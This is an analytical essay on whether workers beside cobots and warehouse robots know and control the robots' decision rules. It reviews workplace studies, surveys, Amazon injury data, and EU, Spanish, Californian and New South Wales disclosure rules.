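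For *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces* (2025), Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues interviewed 36 managers and operators at 15 small and medium-sized Dutch firms. The firms' cobots were rigid, self-contained machines that handled one or a few products in large quantities. Operators reported more motivating work, but that category covers a dozen job characteristics, including autonomy, so the result doesn't show that they made more decisions.

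The same operators had out-of-the-loop problems. People who share a task with a reliable machine tend to stop following what it does, so when it fails they are slower to notice the failure, find its cause and fix it. This complicates the idea that predictability gives control, since operators stop watching a cobot partly because it does the same thing all day. The study is based on 36 interviews across 15 firms, fewer than three per firm on average, and some were with managers, so it is better for identifying such problems than for estimating how common they are.

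### Designing a task with the people who do it

Workers can also take part before the decisions are fixed. *Achieving Meaningful Collaboration* (Mol, Peternel and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at KLM Engine Services, where mechanics repair aircraft engines. One of their jobs is blending, which means grinding small damage on a fan blade smooth. Blending takes skill, and the researchers thought a robot might assist the mechanics without taking over the job.

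Researchers visited a workshop, then built a simplified version of its task in a laboratory to compare ways of dividing the roles between person and robot. The division affected how participants rated their workload, acceptance of the system and wellbeing. Participants also went about the task in different ways, which suggested that the robot should adapt to the individual.

The researchers then took a prototype cobot to the workshop floor. It could share control of the tool with a worker or learn from a worker's demonstration. Workers who tried it or saw it at work asked for changes to the hardware, layout and software, and the discussions also produced an alternative without a robot. The team ended up with two designs, a mechanical device for a single type of blade and a more flexible robot that workers could adjust to their own way of working.

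The mechanical device matters for worker control because it opened discussion of whether to use a robot at all. In most of the allocation experiments, people could divide the work with the robot but could not refuse to use one. People without training in robotics could also handle and criticise the device, which helped them show the engineers how the job should be done.

Mol and colleagues' paper is a short report of work in progress. They don't give the number of workers who took part or measure whether the workers had more control afterwards. They also don't say who would choose between the two designs. A company that consults its mechanics about a robot's grip may still set the number of blades per shift without asking them.

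### How a target undoes formal control

Workplace studies are most useful for finding controls that workers formally have but that don't work in practice. In Hosseini and colleagues' mock warehouse, the vehicle waited until the picker confirmed a pick, which gave the picker time to check the product. If the same system had a demanding target, a picker may learn to tap "confirm" while still reaching for the shelf, so that the vehicle leaves a second or two sooner. The picker could still hold the vehicle back but would use the button only to hurry it. The software would record quick, regular picks, and a manager reading the log would conclude that the picker had full control over the pace.

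That example is hypothetical, but the pressure it describes is plausible. Hosseini and colleagues, citing Berkers and colleagues, note that robots allow an employer to monitor pickers continuously, and that pickers could feel compelled to match the robots' pace to meet their targets. Someone who watched the picker for a morning would notice the early taps. An interviewer might also hear about them if the worker trusted that the answer would not reach a supervisor. Workers have good reason to keep quiet about informal workarounds, including helpful ones such as sliding a part towards a gripper to get the easier task, because management may forbid them if it finds out.

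A weakness of all such research is that companies decide whether to let researchers in, and those with the harshest targets have the least reason to agree. People who found the work unbearable may also have left before the interviews began.

Even a study with excellent access would struggle to measure the effect of one disclosure. If a warehouse starts explaining its targets in the same month that it brings in new robots, retrains its staff and changes the bonus, any of the four changes could be the reason pickers report more control three months later. The company could instead explain the target at five stations but not at five others, but the pickers who heard the explanation would tell the rest. Such a comparison would work reasonably well for a light that marks the next rack, because only the person at the station can see it.

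## Surveys and injury records

A company can keep researchers out of its warehouse, but it cannot easily stop employees from answering a questionnaire at home. Surveys and injury records therefore cover thousands of people whom interviewers would never meet. They are less detailed than interviews, though, and a survey of 20 countries rarely identifies which machine each respondent works with.

### Help when needed

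*Studying Worker Perceptions on Safety, Autonomy, and Job Security in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kaur, Banerjee and Banerjee, 2023) surveyed 530 blue-collar workers about cobots. According to Glawe and colleagues' summary, workers kept their autonomy with cobots that helped only when needed and had the least autonomy with cobots that never helped or always did.

A cobot that always helps takes over work the person might prefer to do, which would explain the low score for constant help. The low score for a cobot that never helps is more surprising, because it leaves all the work to the person. Perhaps people who have to lift a heavy part beside an idle machine do not feel they chose to lift it. Glawe and colleagues do not report the size of the differences, or whether the workers had used such cobots or only imagined them.

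"When needed" also doesn't specify who decides that the worker needs help. The worker decides if they call the cobot with a button. If the cobot decides using its camera, even a fairly accurate rule can lead to a lot of unwanted help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker wants help in 50 of 500 cycles and doesn't want it in the other 450, and that the cobot judges 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It helps in 45 of the 50 cycles, but also in 45 of the 450, so half of its help is unwanted. A worker who knows that the cobot reacts to any pause longer than three seconds can at least avoid unwanted help by not pausing that long.

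### Robots and autonomy in 20 countries

*Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) examined whether people have less autonomy in industries that are adding robots. It used answers from 26,039 workers in 14 industries and 20 European countries to the European Working Conditions Surveys of 2010, 2015 and 2021. The autonomy index combined three yes-or-no questions about whether people could choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods, and their speed. The index covers much of worker control, but not task allocation or the power to stop a machine.

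Nikolova and colleagues used International Federation of Robotics counts to calculate the growth in industrial robots per 10,000 workers in each industry and country over a four-year period before each survey. Something else might affect both robot purchases and autonomy in an industry, which would make a plain comparison misleading. They therefore used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that shifts robot purchases and that they assume affects autonomy only through those purchases. Their instrument was robot growth in the same industry in the other countries. A dispute at an Italian car maker, for example, should not affect how many robots car makers buy in Sweden.

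With this method, doubling robotisation lowers autonomy by 1 per cent. Nikolova and colleagues scaled the autonomy index to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so 1 per cent is half a point, or a twentieth of a standard deviation. The percentage depends on that scaling and would be half as large if the average were 100 with the same spread. The effect is roughly equivalent to six workers in 100 changing one of their three answers from yes to no.

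Nikolova and colleagues argue that small effects add up. They estimate that autonomy would fall by 7.5 per cent if the food industry raised its robot density to that of the automotive industry, multiplying their 1 per cent effect by the 7.5-fold increase. But their regression measures robots on a roughly logarithmic scale, so each doubling has about the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 robots per 10,000 workers is about three doublings, for which their coefficient of 0.501 implies a loss of roughly 1.1 points, or 2 per cent.

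If scheduling software spread through the same industries in every country while they were buying robots, the instrument would not separate the software's effect on worker control from that of the robots. Nikolova and colleagues control for investment in computers and software, which should remove part of this problem, and acknowledge that nobody can test the instrument's central assumption. Their regressions also control for country and year but not for industry. Car plants may have given workers little say over the order and speed of their work long before the latest robots arrived, and this could look like an effect of robots. Average autonomy within industries stayed fairly stable across the three surveys, although robots per worker rose by an average of 389 per cent between 2005 and 2020.

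Nearly all of the loss of autonomy fell on people whose jobs involve repetitive hand or arm movements. Robotisation did not reduce autonomy among people who work with computers. Nikolova and colleagues take computer work as a sign that the worker controls the machine, but a planner who schedules the robots and a packer who follows instructions on a screen could both say that they work with a computer.

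Barrett and colleagues studied a hospital pharmacy where a new drug-dispensing robot had opposite effects on different groups of workers. Pharmacists had more time to advise patients. Assistants lost autonomy because the robot now determined where each item went. Technicians gained status because only they were allowed to fix the robot when it stalled, even if an assistant knew how.

The main result reversed in the 2021 survey, where more robots were associated with more autonomy. Workers may have adapted, but interviewers had also switched to the telephone during the pandemic, and 54 per cent of that year's sample had higher education, up from about 30 per cent. Nikolova and colleagues' data also do not show whether any respondent worked with a robot. The data count industrial robots of all kinds, so someone who works in a car plant counts as exposed even if their job never brings them near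 a robot.

### What workers expect

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), an MIT survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, found that more expected new technology to benefit their autonomy than to harm it. This optimism does not contradict a small measured loss of autonomy in industries with many robots, because workers were giving their expectations about technology in general, and people in many of the jobs surveyed may never work beside a robot arm.

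The survey included an experiment on whether financial incentives or a say in how an employer uses automation would change respondents' views of it. The prospect of financial incentives improved their views, but the prospect of more input had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that workers do not care about control, because the experiment measured attitudes to automation, and someone may want a veto over a robot without viewing automation more favorably as a result. Respondents may also have doubted that an employer would act on their input.

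In another part of the survey, on design, *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* randomly assigned people to see pictures of humanoid robots, robot arms or mobile machines and asked how comfortable they would feel around them. The pictures could not show how a robot decides what to do next, so people could judge only its appearance.

### What managers know about the software

Management software is easier to count, because managers know what their firm has bought. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covered 15 uses of such software, including allocating work, giving instructions, tracking speed and setting targets. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firm used software for at least one of these purposes, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany,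 Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

These shares are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm that uses a program only to draw up shifts counts the same as one whose software sets every picker's hourly target. The number of uses per firm is more informative. In the United States, more than three-quarters of managers reported at least ten of the 15, while most Japanese firms with any such software had only one type. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a policy brief on the same survey, reports that 69 per cent of firms in the four European countries used software to instruct workers, but only 35 per cent used it to evaluate them.

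Among managers whose firms used these tools, 27 per cent said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions. A manager who cannot follow the logic cannot explain to a worker why today's target is higher. Some of the other 73 per cent may not understand it either, since they may never have tried to trace a decision.

In the same survey, managers at almost two-thirds of firms said the firm had consulted workers or their representatives about the software. A manager might count a meeting held after the firm had signed the contract, and employees might remember it differently. The answers also concern management software, so they do not show how often employers consult workers before installing a robot at their workstation.

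Two European sources study workers or robots more directly. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues used a 2024–2025 survey of the working-age population in all 27 EU countries. The survey covers digital tools, monitoring and algorithmic management, so researchers can use it to check managers' claims about software against workers' experience. Eurofound (2024), the EU agency for living and working conditions, combined survey data with case studies of advanced robots to describe how these robots change the organisation of work. Neither source gives an established figure for the share of workers whose employers informed or consulted them about a robot. Nikolova and colleagues list consultation over new technology among the subjects that still need research.

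### Injuries at Amazon

Amazon's injury records show how injuries change when robots alter the pace and content of people's work. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe injuries at warehouses with robots than at those without. The data came from more than 140 warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

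*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), an article from Greenwood's university, George Mason, explains the two categories of injury. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, make people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains from repeated movements, often lead to lighter duties but no absence. Robots take over much of the heavy lifting and long walking, which would explain the drop in severe injuries.

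Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to faster work. The increase was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive, and some reported that Amazon expected them to pick two to three times as many items as workers at other sites.

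Both pieces of evidence fit the explanation, but neither is conclusive. Busy periods may also bring longer hours and inexperienced staff, and people who post about their jobs are not a random sample. Amazon chose which warehouses got robots, so some of the gap between sites could come from differences in their buildings, goods or workforce.

Amazon has published a general defence of its robots, though not a direct answer to this study. Amazon says that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time incidents in 2022 than its other sites. The lower rate of lost-time incidents agrees with Burtch and colleagues' result for severe injuries. Whether the overall rate could also have been lower depends on the mix of injuries. The table applies their two percentages to 100 injuries at a site without robots:

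| Severe injuries among the 100 | Severe, with robots | Non-severe, with robots | Total, with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 142 | 154 |
| 50 | 30 | 89 | 119 |
| 80 | 48 | 35 | 83 |

Total injuries fall only if severe injuries make up more than about 66 per cent of injuries at sites without robots. Amazon's claim could therefore be true for 2022 if most of its injuries were severe, or if conditions had changed since 2020.

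Earlier investigations seem to contradict the drop in severe injuries. In 2020, Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* reported the investigative outlet Reveal's finding that serious injuries were more than 50 per cent more frequent at robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's figure for 2019 of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, over 54 per cent above the rate elsewhere. Part of the conflict may arise because these sources counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious. If so, a rise of 54 per cent would match the first row of the table, where only a fifth of injuries at sites without robots are severe. Unadjusted rates could also reflect other differences between the sites.

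These figures all depend on what Amazon records. The US Senate's HELP Committee, which covers health and labour, accused the company of manipulating its injury data to make its warehouses look safer and of falsely claiming that workers have no quotas. If robotic and other sites under-reported to the same degree, the ratio between them would hardly change, but the true rise at robotic sites would be larger than 77 per cent if managers at the busiest sites recorded fewer minor injuries.

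Researchers could learn little about workers' control even from perfect injury records. A picker who chooses to speed up for a bonus and one who speeds up because software raised the target can get the same wrist strain. Researchers also cannot tell from the records whether either picker knew how Amazon set the rate.

### Asking workers about the decision rule

None of the published results above shows whether workers knew the decision rule of the robot beside them. The European index comes closest to measuring control, but its three questions concern the job as a whole. The OECD asked about the logic of decisions, but its question was for managers and concerned software.

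Asking "Do you understand how the robot decides?" would not fill this gap, because people can say yes in good faith and be wrong. A short set of questions could separate what employers told workers from what workers can predict and change:

| Question | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| In the past month, did you work within reach of a robot that chose some of its own actions? | Whether the other questions apply |
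| Has anyone explained how it makes those choices? If so, before or after you started working with it? | Rule disclosure, and its timing |
| Think of a choice it often makes. What would have to be different for it to choose something else? | Whether the worker can state a rule |
| If you disagree with its choice, can you change it for that moment, for good, or not at all? | Formal control |
| When did you last do so, and what happened? | Whether the control works in practice |

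The third question matters most. To check the answers, researchers would need the robot's documentation, or test results if the robot uses a learned policy, so they would have to recruit through workplaces.

Adding the questions to a general survey would be cheaper but would reach few people who work with such robots. If, hypothetically, 3 per cent of workers did, a national sample of 1,000 would include about 30 of them. An estimate that half of them knew the rule would then have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A sample drawn from workplaces known to have such robots could give a much more precise estimate from the same number of interviews.

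## What law and standards require to be disclosed

Workers may be unable to state a robot's decision rule because their employer never explained it. In some places, the employer or the robot's manufacturer now has a legal duty to disclose at least part of the rule. These duties differ in who must inform whom, how much they must disclose and how early. Several took effect only in 2026 or are not yet in force.

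### From the manufacturer to the operator

The European Union sets manufacturers' duties in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. According to a guide by the automation company Pilz, manufacturers have had 42 months to prepare.

Annex III lists the health and safety requirements for a machine's design. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt machinery that has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with varying levels of autonomy so that it gives operators understandable information about its "planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)". At the assembly bench, this would mean disclosing both intent and reason, for example with a light on part A and the message "A is nearer". The word "planned" implies that both should come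 before the arm acts. The passage does not mention the general rule, so a robot could give a reason in every cycle without anyone explaining that it always takes the nearer part.

The requirement is also fairly weak. It is one of the ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account when reducing the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress to the minimum possible. It sets no minimum warning time, so a manufacturer might argue that half a second is enough. A signal that late would be useless to a worker who is already reaching, by the reasoning in the formal models.

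The passage's scope is also uncertain, because the regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The testing company Intertek (2025) reports considerable debate about the term among AI practitioners and legal experts. The passage covers a policy that keeps learning at the bench, but probably not the robot in the cell, because an engineer wrote its nearest-part rule and the rule does not evolve. A policy that developers trained and then froze before selling the robot is harder to classify.

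The drafting history does not settle whether the duty covers cobots. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)202* shows that the European Commission's 2021 proposal described machines "known as collaborative robots or cobots" that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. The final version kept the description but dropped the name. Legislators evidently had cobots in mind, but the duty does not depend on whether a machine is a cobot.

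A robot that follows a simple rule may therefore be put to work without any explanation, while a manufacturer that uses a learned policy has to supply reasons, which are much harder to get right for such a policy. The passage requires the message to be comprehensible but sets no test of whether the stated reason is the real cause. A screen could read "A is nearer" when the robot is responding to the lighting, and the message would still be comprehensible.

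Other requirements in Annex III give operators some power over the machine:

- Each workstation needs a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards, and stopping takes priority over starting.
- Manufacturers should avoid "a machine-determined work rate". This is another ergonomic principle, and it applies to ordinary machinery as well. A robot that presents a part every forty seconds, whether or not the worker is ready, is hard to reconcile with it.
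- With self-evolving machinery, it must be possible at all times to correct the machine "in order to maintain its inherent safety".

The power to correct the machine serves safety, so it would not clearly cover a worker who prefers part A for variety. It would more plausibly cover a worker whose shoulder hurts. The text does not specify who may make the correction, and a manufacturer could reserve it for a technician. Annex III also requires manufacturers to block changes to the machine's settings or rules, including by operators, if they could create a hazard. The manufacturer sets the limits in its risk assessment, even for a seemingly harmless rule such as letting the worker pick first.

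Self-evolving machines must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions made by their software, and to keep the data for a year. The data may be used only to show that the machine conforms to the rules when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This provision therefore gives workers no right to see the data, even to find out why a robot arm moved as it did in an accident.

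### What the technical standards add

ISO 10218, the robot safety standard whose 2025 edition left out the term "collaborative robot", covers physical safety. Part 1 applies to the robot's manufacturer and Part 2 to the integrator who builds the robot into a cell. Both parts require stop functions and "information for use", meaning documents on how to install, operate and maintain the equipment safely. These documents normally go to the employer, and whether workers read them depends on their training. They deal with hazards such as a trapped hand, so an integrator could write thorough documentation without describing how the robot chooses between actions.

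IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, comes closer to the decision rule. It has separate scales for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators, and each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The levels for users translate to the assembly cell roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets | In the assembly cell |
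|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of how the system behaves, with example situations | A handbook with drawings of bench layouts and the robot's choice in each |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator in which the worker moves the parts and watches what the robot does |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | "Part A was nearer" |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | "If B were nearer, I would take B" |
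| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Fewer messages once the worker knows the robot |

Level 4 is the most useful for predicting what the robot will do in new situations, because a worker who asks enough what-if questions can work out the rule. The worker could also ask during a break, which matters when the work cycle is short. Level 5 ranks higher but might help less, because continuous explanations take attention and the worker must still infer the rule from single cases.

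IEEE 7001 is voluntary and does not specify which level of transparency a particular robot needs. An employer could write "level 4 for users" into a purchase contract, which would be a fairly easy way to get rule disclosure before any law requires it. The levels cover only what people can find out, so a worker with a level 5 robot may still have no way to make it act differently.

### Spain's duties on employers

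Since 2021, article 64.4(d) of the Workers' Statute, Spain's main employment law, has required employers to tell works councils the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms that affect decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job (BOE, 2021). Legislators acted because of delivery platforms, but the labour ministry confirmed in its *Consulta pública previa sobre el anteproyecto de ley* (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, 2026) that the article applies to every company that uses such algorithms, in any sector.

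The employment lawyer Pire (2026) reports in *«Lo decidió el sistema» ya no es una respuesta* that Spain's National Court ruled on 4 July 2025 that a company violates trade-union freedom if it refuses to give workers' representatives this information. But this right helps only where workers have representatives, and Pire notes that many small and medium-sized firms have none.

Royal Decree 723/2026 closes that gap by giving the right to each worker. Since 5 October 2026, employers have had to disclose in writing that they use algorithmic or automated decision-making systems. If these help determine working conditions, employers must also disclose the systems' "guidelines, criteria and rules of operation", as translated in The Legal 500's *Algorithmic Transparency At Work* (2026). The decree names decisions on working hours, task assignment, pay, promotion, place of work and dismissal, according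 to Diario de Avisos' *El BOE cambia las reglas para las empresas* (2026).

The government strengthened this duty late in the process. The Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's March 2026 draft, *Real Decreto por el que se transpone la Directiva (UE) 2019/1152* (2026), would have required employers to disclose only that a system existed and which working conditions it affected, and only if it processed personal data. A robot that measures the distance to two metal parts processes little or no personal data, so the worker in the assembly cell would probably have learned nothing. The wording that The Legal 500 quotes from the final decree does not include the personal-data condition.

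New employees must receive the information before they start work. Existing employees must ask for it, and the employer has 30 working days to answer. At 500 cycles a shift, a worker may complete 15,000 cycles beside the robot before learning the rule. CGT Andalucía's *Más transparencia en las condiciones de trabajo* (2026), a trade union guide, adds that the general duty applies only to employment that lasts more than four weeks. A temporary worker hired for two weeks therefore has no right to the information, although temporary workers have the least time to learn how the robot behaves by watching it.

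### Whether the decree covers a cobot that allocates tasks

The decree arguably covers the nearest-part rule because its list includes task assignment. It also refers to "algorithmic or automated" systems, so it does not matter that the rule is simple and that nobody trained it. In Infobae's *Un abogado laboralista advierte que los trabajadores tienen derecho a saber* (2026), the lawyer Alejandro de Paz argues that the duty can extend to programs that distribute tasks even if they use no generative AI. The Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's 2022 guide to article 64.4(d) also counts automated task assignment among the ways employers direct work by algorithm.

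An employer could object that the decree concerns decisions on working conditions and that its other examples are lasting features of a job, whereas the choice of which of two parts a worker fits next is a much smaller matter. The employer could add that the robot decides only its own movements.

The second objection is weak because when two subtasks remain and the robot takes one, the worker is left with the other. The objection about scale is stronger for any single cycle, but the effects add up. A robot that leaves the worker the heavy part in 300 of 500 cycles affects the physical strain of the job about as much as a rota would. The most sensible reading is that the employer must explain the rule once, not give notice each time the robot reaches for a part. That reading is based only on the wording, and labour inspectors or courts may take a narrower view.

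The duty applies more clearly to a screen that assigns the worker subtasks, or to warehouse software that sets hourly targets and affects pay or dismissal. A picker in Spain could use the decree to ask which of the four possible rules had raised the target to 330. The chair of a European Parliament delegation that visited Amazon sites in Germany and Poland said workers there lacked this kind of information.

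### How much detail is enough

According to De Paz, employers need not hand over source code, but a general notice that they use software to organise work is not enough. Trade secrets can protect technical details but do not justify withholding the criteria altogether. According to The Legal 500's summary, the ministry's guide recommends disclosing the variables, their weighting, the degree of human intervention and the likely consequences for employees. A notice such as "The robot takes the part nearer its gripper, and the camera misjudges shiny parts" would probably satisfy this, whereas "The robot optimises the workflow" would not.

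A learned policy is harder to describe in these terms. An employer could list what the robot's camera captures, report that the robot chose the nearer part in 57 of 60 test layouts, and describe the three exceptions. It is an open question whether this counts as disclosing the "rules", but it would help a worker more than a one-sentence rule stated as if it always held.

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to supply instructions and, for some machines, reasons for planned actions, but the passages described above do not require them to give the buyer the decision rule. An employer might therefore owe workers an explanation that the supplier never provided. The Legal 500 advises companies to make sure they have the technical information they need. This can be difficult, since some managers in the OECD's survey could not follow the logic of their own firms' tools.

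Retraining causes a further difficulty. Employers must notify workers of changes no later than the day they take effect. If an engineer retrains the robot overnight, a note on the bench in the morning might meet this requirement, even though the worker has had no time to adjust. If the robot learns continuously, its rule might change a little every day, and employers are unlikely to issue daily notices. They have an incentive instead to describe the rule so loosely that it stays true after every update, for example "the robot takes whichever part is easier to reach". Such a description would not help the worker predict much.

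Onda Cero's *Nueva obligación para las empresas* (2026) reports that a company that fails to adapt its contracts can be fined up to 750 euros. An employer who considers its decision rule valuable might prefer to pay the fine rather than disclose it. A union lawsuit over article 64.4(d) is probably a greater deterrent.

### European rules on AI and personal data

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers who want to use a high-risk AI system at work to first inform the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. It does not require employers to explain how the system decides. The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duty to inform workers from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

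The robot in the assembly cell would probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. That category covers task allocation only if it depends on individual behaviour or personal traits, and this robot chooses parts by their distance from its gripper. The Act's definition of AI also normally excludes rules that people wrote by hand. The answer would change if the robot were built to learn that one worker was quicker with part B and to always leave that part for her. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions that significantly affect them, but a single reach for a part would not qualify.

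Data protection law is similarly limited, because the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions about them only when those decisions are fully automated. Pire explains that, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a worker must be able to understand which data the system used and how they influenced the result, so a mathematical formula or a generic description is not enough. Employers can't avoid the duty by having somebody sign whatever the machine proposes. Spain's data protection agency insists that the reviewer have a real ability to correct the outcome, and theories of meaningful human control include a similar condition.

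All these protections apply only when the system decides something about a person. A cobot that measures only parts does not seem to do that, even though its choice determines the person's next task.

The strictest European rules on algorithmic management apply to platform work, such as delivery jobs that people get through an app. Directive 2024/2831 requires platforms to give workers detailed information about automated monitoring and decision-making, have humans review important decisions, and explain decisions on request. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and in mid-November Spain had only a preliminary draft. Assemblers whose robots leave them the next subtask will not have these rights under the directive, because they don't do platform work.

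### California's retreat from advance notice

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 7, that would have required broad advance notice of automated systems at work, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. According to a guide for employers in The National Law Review (2026), he did so because the notification requirements were too broad. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

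SB 947 concerns only discipline and dismissal. Employers may not base these decisions solely on an automated system's output. If they rely primarily on that output, a person must corroborate it, and the employer must notify the worker after the decision. The worker can then request a description of their own data that the system used.

If an employer disciplined a picker mainly because software had flagged missed targets, the picker would learn that the software was the main basis for the decision, that somebody had checked its output, and whom to contact. On request, the picker would get a description of their data, presumably including the number of picks. The notice would not have to explain why the target was 330. A worker who is never disciplined would learn nothing under this law, even if software assigned their tasks.

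Employers had reasonable objections to broad notice. Firms use software for almost everything, so if they had to announce every tool, workers might miss the notice that mattered among many about trivial programs. Small firms would have the same paperwork as large ones. People might also game a rule once they know it, as at the picking station. A narrow law focuses effort on decisions that can lead to someone losing their job.

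However, notice after a decision cannot help a worker avoid the problem. A picker who knew in advance that a system did not account for time lost when a robot stopped could report each stop as it happened, instead of reconstructing a month of stops for an appeal. Worker representatives also cannot bargain over a rule before it takes effect unless someone tells them about it. Most automated decisions at work concern matters other than discipline. According to a second, more critical article in The National Law Review (2026), about four in ten US workers receive their schedules or assignments from automated systems.

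The objection to trivial notices is a good argument against requiring notice of every tool, but a weaker one against telling people how a system assigns their tasks or sets their pace. Spain's decree takes a middle course by requiring employers to explain only the systems that affect working conditions. It isn't always clear which systems do, as the case of the cobot shows, and employers pay for legal advice as a result. Even so, this uncertainty seems a smaller problem than leaving task allocation out of disclosure entirely. Employers can also often prevent gaming by choosing a better rule.

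On enforcement, the National Law Review's guide for employers emphasizes civil penalties of $500 per violation, possible punitive damages, and a burden of proof that can shift to the employer. The publication's critical article objects that workers cannot claim lost wages or compensation for distress, and mostly depend on the state to act for them.

### New South Wales treats the software as a hazard

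In the Australian state of New South Wales, the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 extends employers' existing safety duty to systems that allocate or monitor work, including AI and algorithmic management tools, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Employers must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that these systems do not create risks through excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or through unlawful discrimination. They cannot avoid liability by blaming the software or its supplier.

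This approach can protect a worker who knows nothing about the algorithm. If a target of 330 picks an hour injures people, the employer may be in breach even after explaining the formula in detail. Under Spain's decree, by contrast, an employer who discloses a formula that sets a punishing pace has met the duty to disclose, and the worker must rely on other laws for protection from that pace.

A safety duty depends on somebody recognising the risk. Workers who do not know that a robot's rule gives them most of the heavy parts may blame their own technique for their pain. The state's safety law already requires employers to consult workers on health and safety matters that affect them, and consultation works better if workers know the rule. A safety duty also does not help workers who dislike the allocation for reasons unrelated to health, such as boredom.

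### What the worker in the assembly cell would learn

Suppose all these duties were in force and applied to the worker at the bench, beside a robot that takes the nearer part under a rule an engineer wrote.

| Duty | Who informs whom | When | What the worker would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | The manufacturer, through the robot, informs the operator | Before each action | The next part and the reason, but only if the robot counts as self-evolving |
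| ISO 10218 | The manufacturer and integrator inform the employer | With the equipment | Hazards, stops and safe use, if the employer passes them on |
| Workers' Statute, article 64.4(d) | The employer informs the works council | While the system is in use | The nearest-part rule, if the works council passes it on |
| Royal Decree 723/2026 | The employer informs each worker | Before the job starts, or within 30 working days of a request | The nearest-part rule, if the decree covers the robot |
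| AI Act, article 26(7) | The employer informs workers and their representatives | Before the system goes into use | Probably nothing |
| SB 947 | The employer informs the worker | After discipline or dismissal | Nothing about the robot's choices |
| New South Wales safety duty | The employer consults workers | When a risk to health arises | Whatever the consultation brings out about the rule |

None of these duties lets the individual worker change the rule. The Machinery Regulation comes closest, since it requires stop controls and requires that people can correct self-evolving machines, but the correction requirement concerns safety. Spanish works councils can use what they learn to bargain, but this power is collective and depends on the union's strength. German law goes further in one respect, requiring employers to get the works council's agreement before introducing technical devices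 that monitor workers' behaviour or performance.

Disclosure can still give the worker some practical power. A worker who has the nearest-part rule in writing can get A by how they place the parts, as in the earlier calculation. But the decree does not protect a worker who does this, and knowing the rule does not help if fixtures hold the parts in place.

The duties would work best together. The Spanish document would explain the rule once, and a signal at the bench would settle cases where both parts look equally near. But the robot with a written rule may be exempt from the duty to signal, and the employer using the self-evolving robot may not be able to write the document.

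### Evidence that the duties work

Most of these duties are too new to have produced measurable results. Article 64.4(d) has been in force for five years, and the National Court's ruling shows that workers' representatives can enforce it. In Italy, the data protection authority fined Foodinho, a subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, 5 million euros for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers, according to Xataka's *Desde hoy, las empresas tienen que explicar a sus trabajadores cómo funciona* (2026). Such cases show that authorities and courts can act against employers, but not that couriers or assemblers afterwards understood the rules better or had more say over their work.

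The experiments on explanations offer indirect evidence. Bagheri and colleagues' participants taught a cobot better when a screen showed them, at the moment they needed it, which parts its rules allowed next. By contrast, a Spanish employee gets a document before the first day of work, along with details of pay, holidays and the collective agreement, and may never look at it again.

Under the Spanish decree, employers must automatically inform people hired just after 5 October 2026, while people hired just before that date have to ask. Researchers could compare the two groups in the same factories some months later by asking each person what would make the robot choose differently. If 60 of 100 later recruits could state the rule, against 40 of 100 earlier ones, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. Colleagues talk to each other, so the true effect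 of the disclosure could be larger than the measured one. To find out whether the knowledge gave people any control, the researchers would also have to record how often each group got the subtask they wanted.
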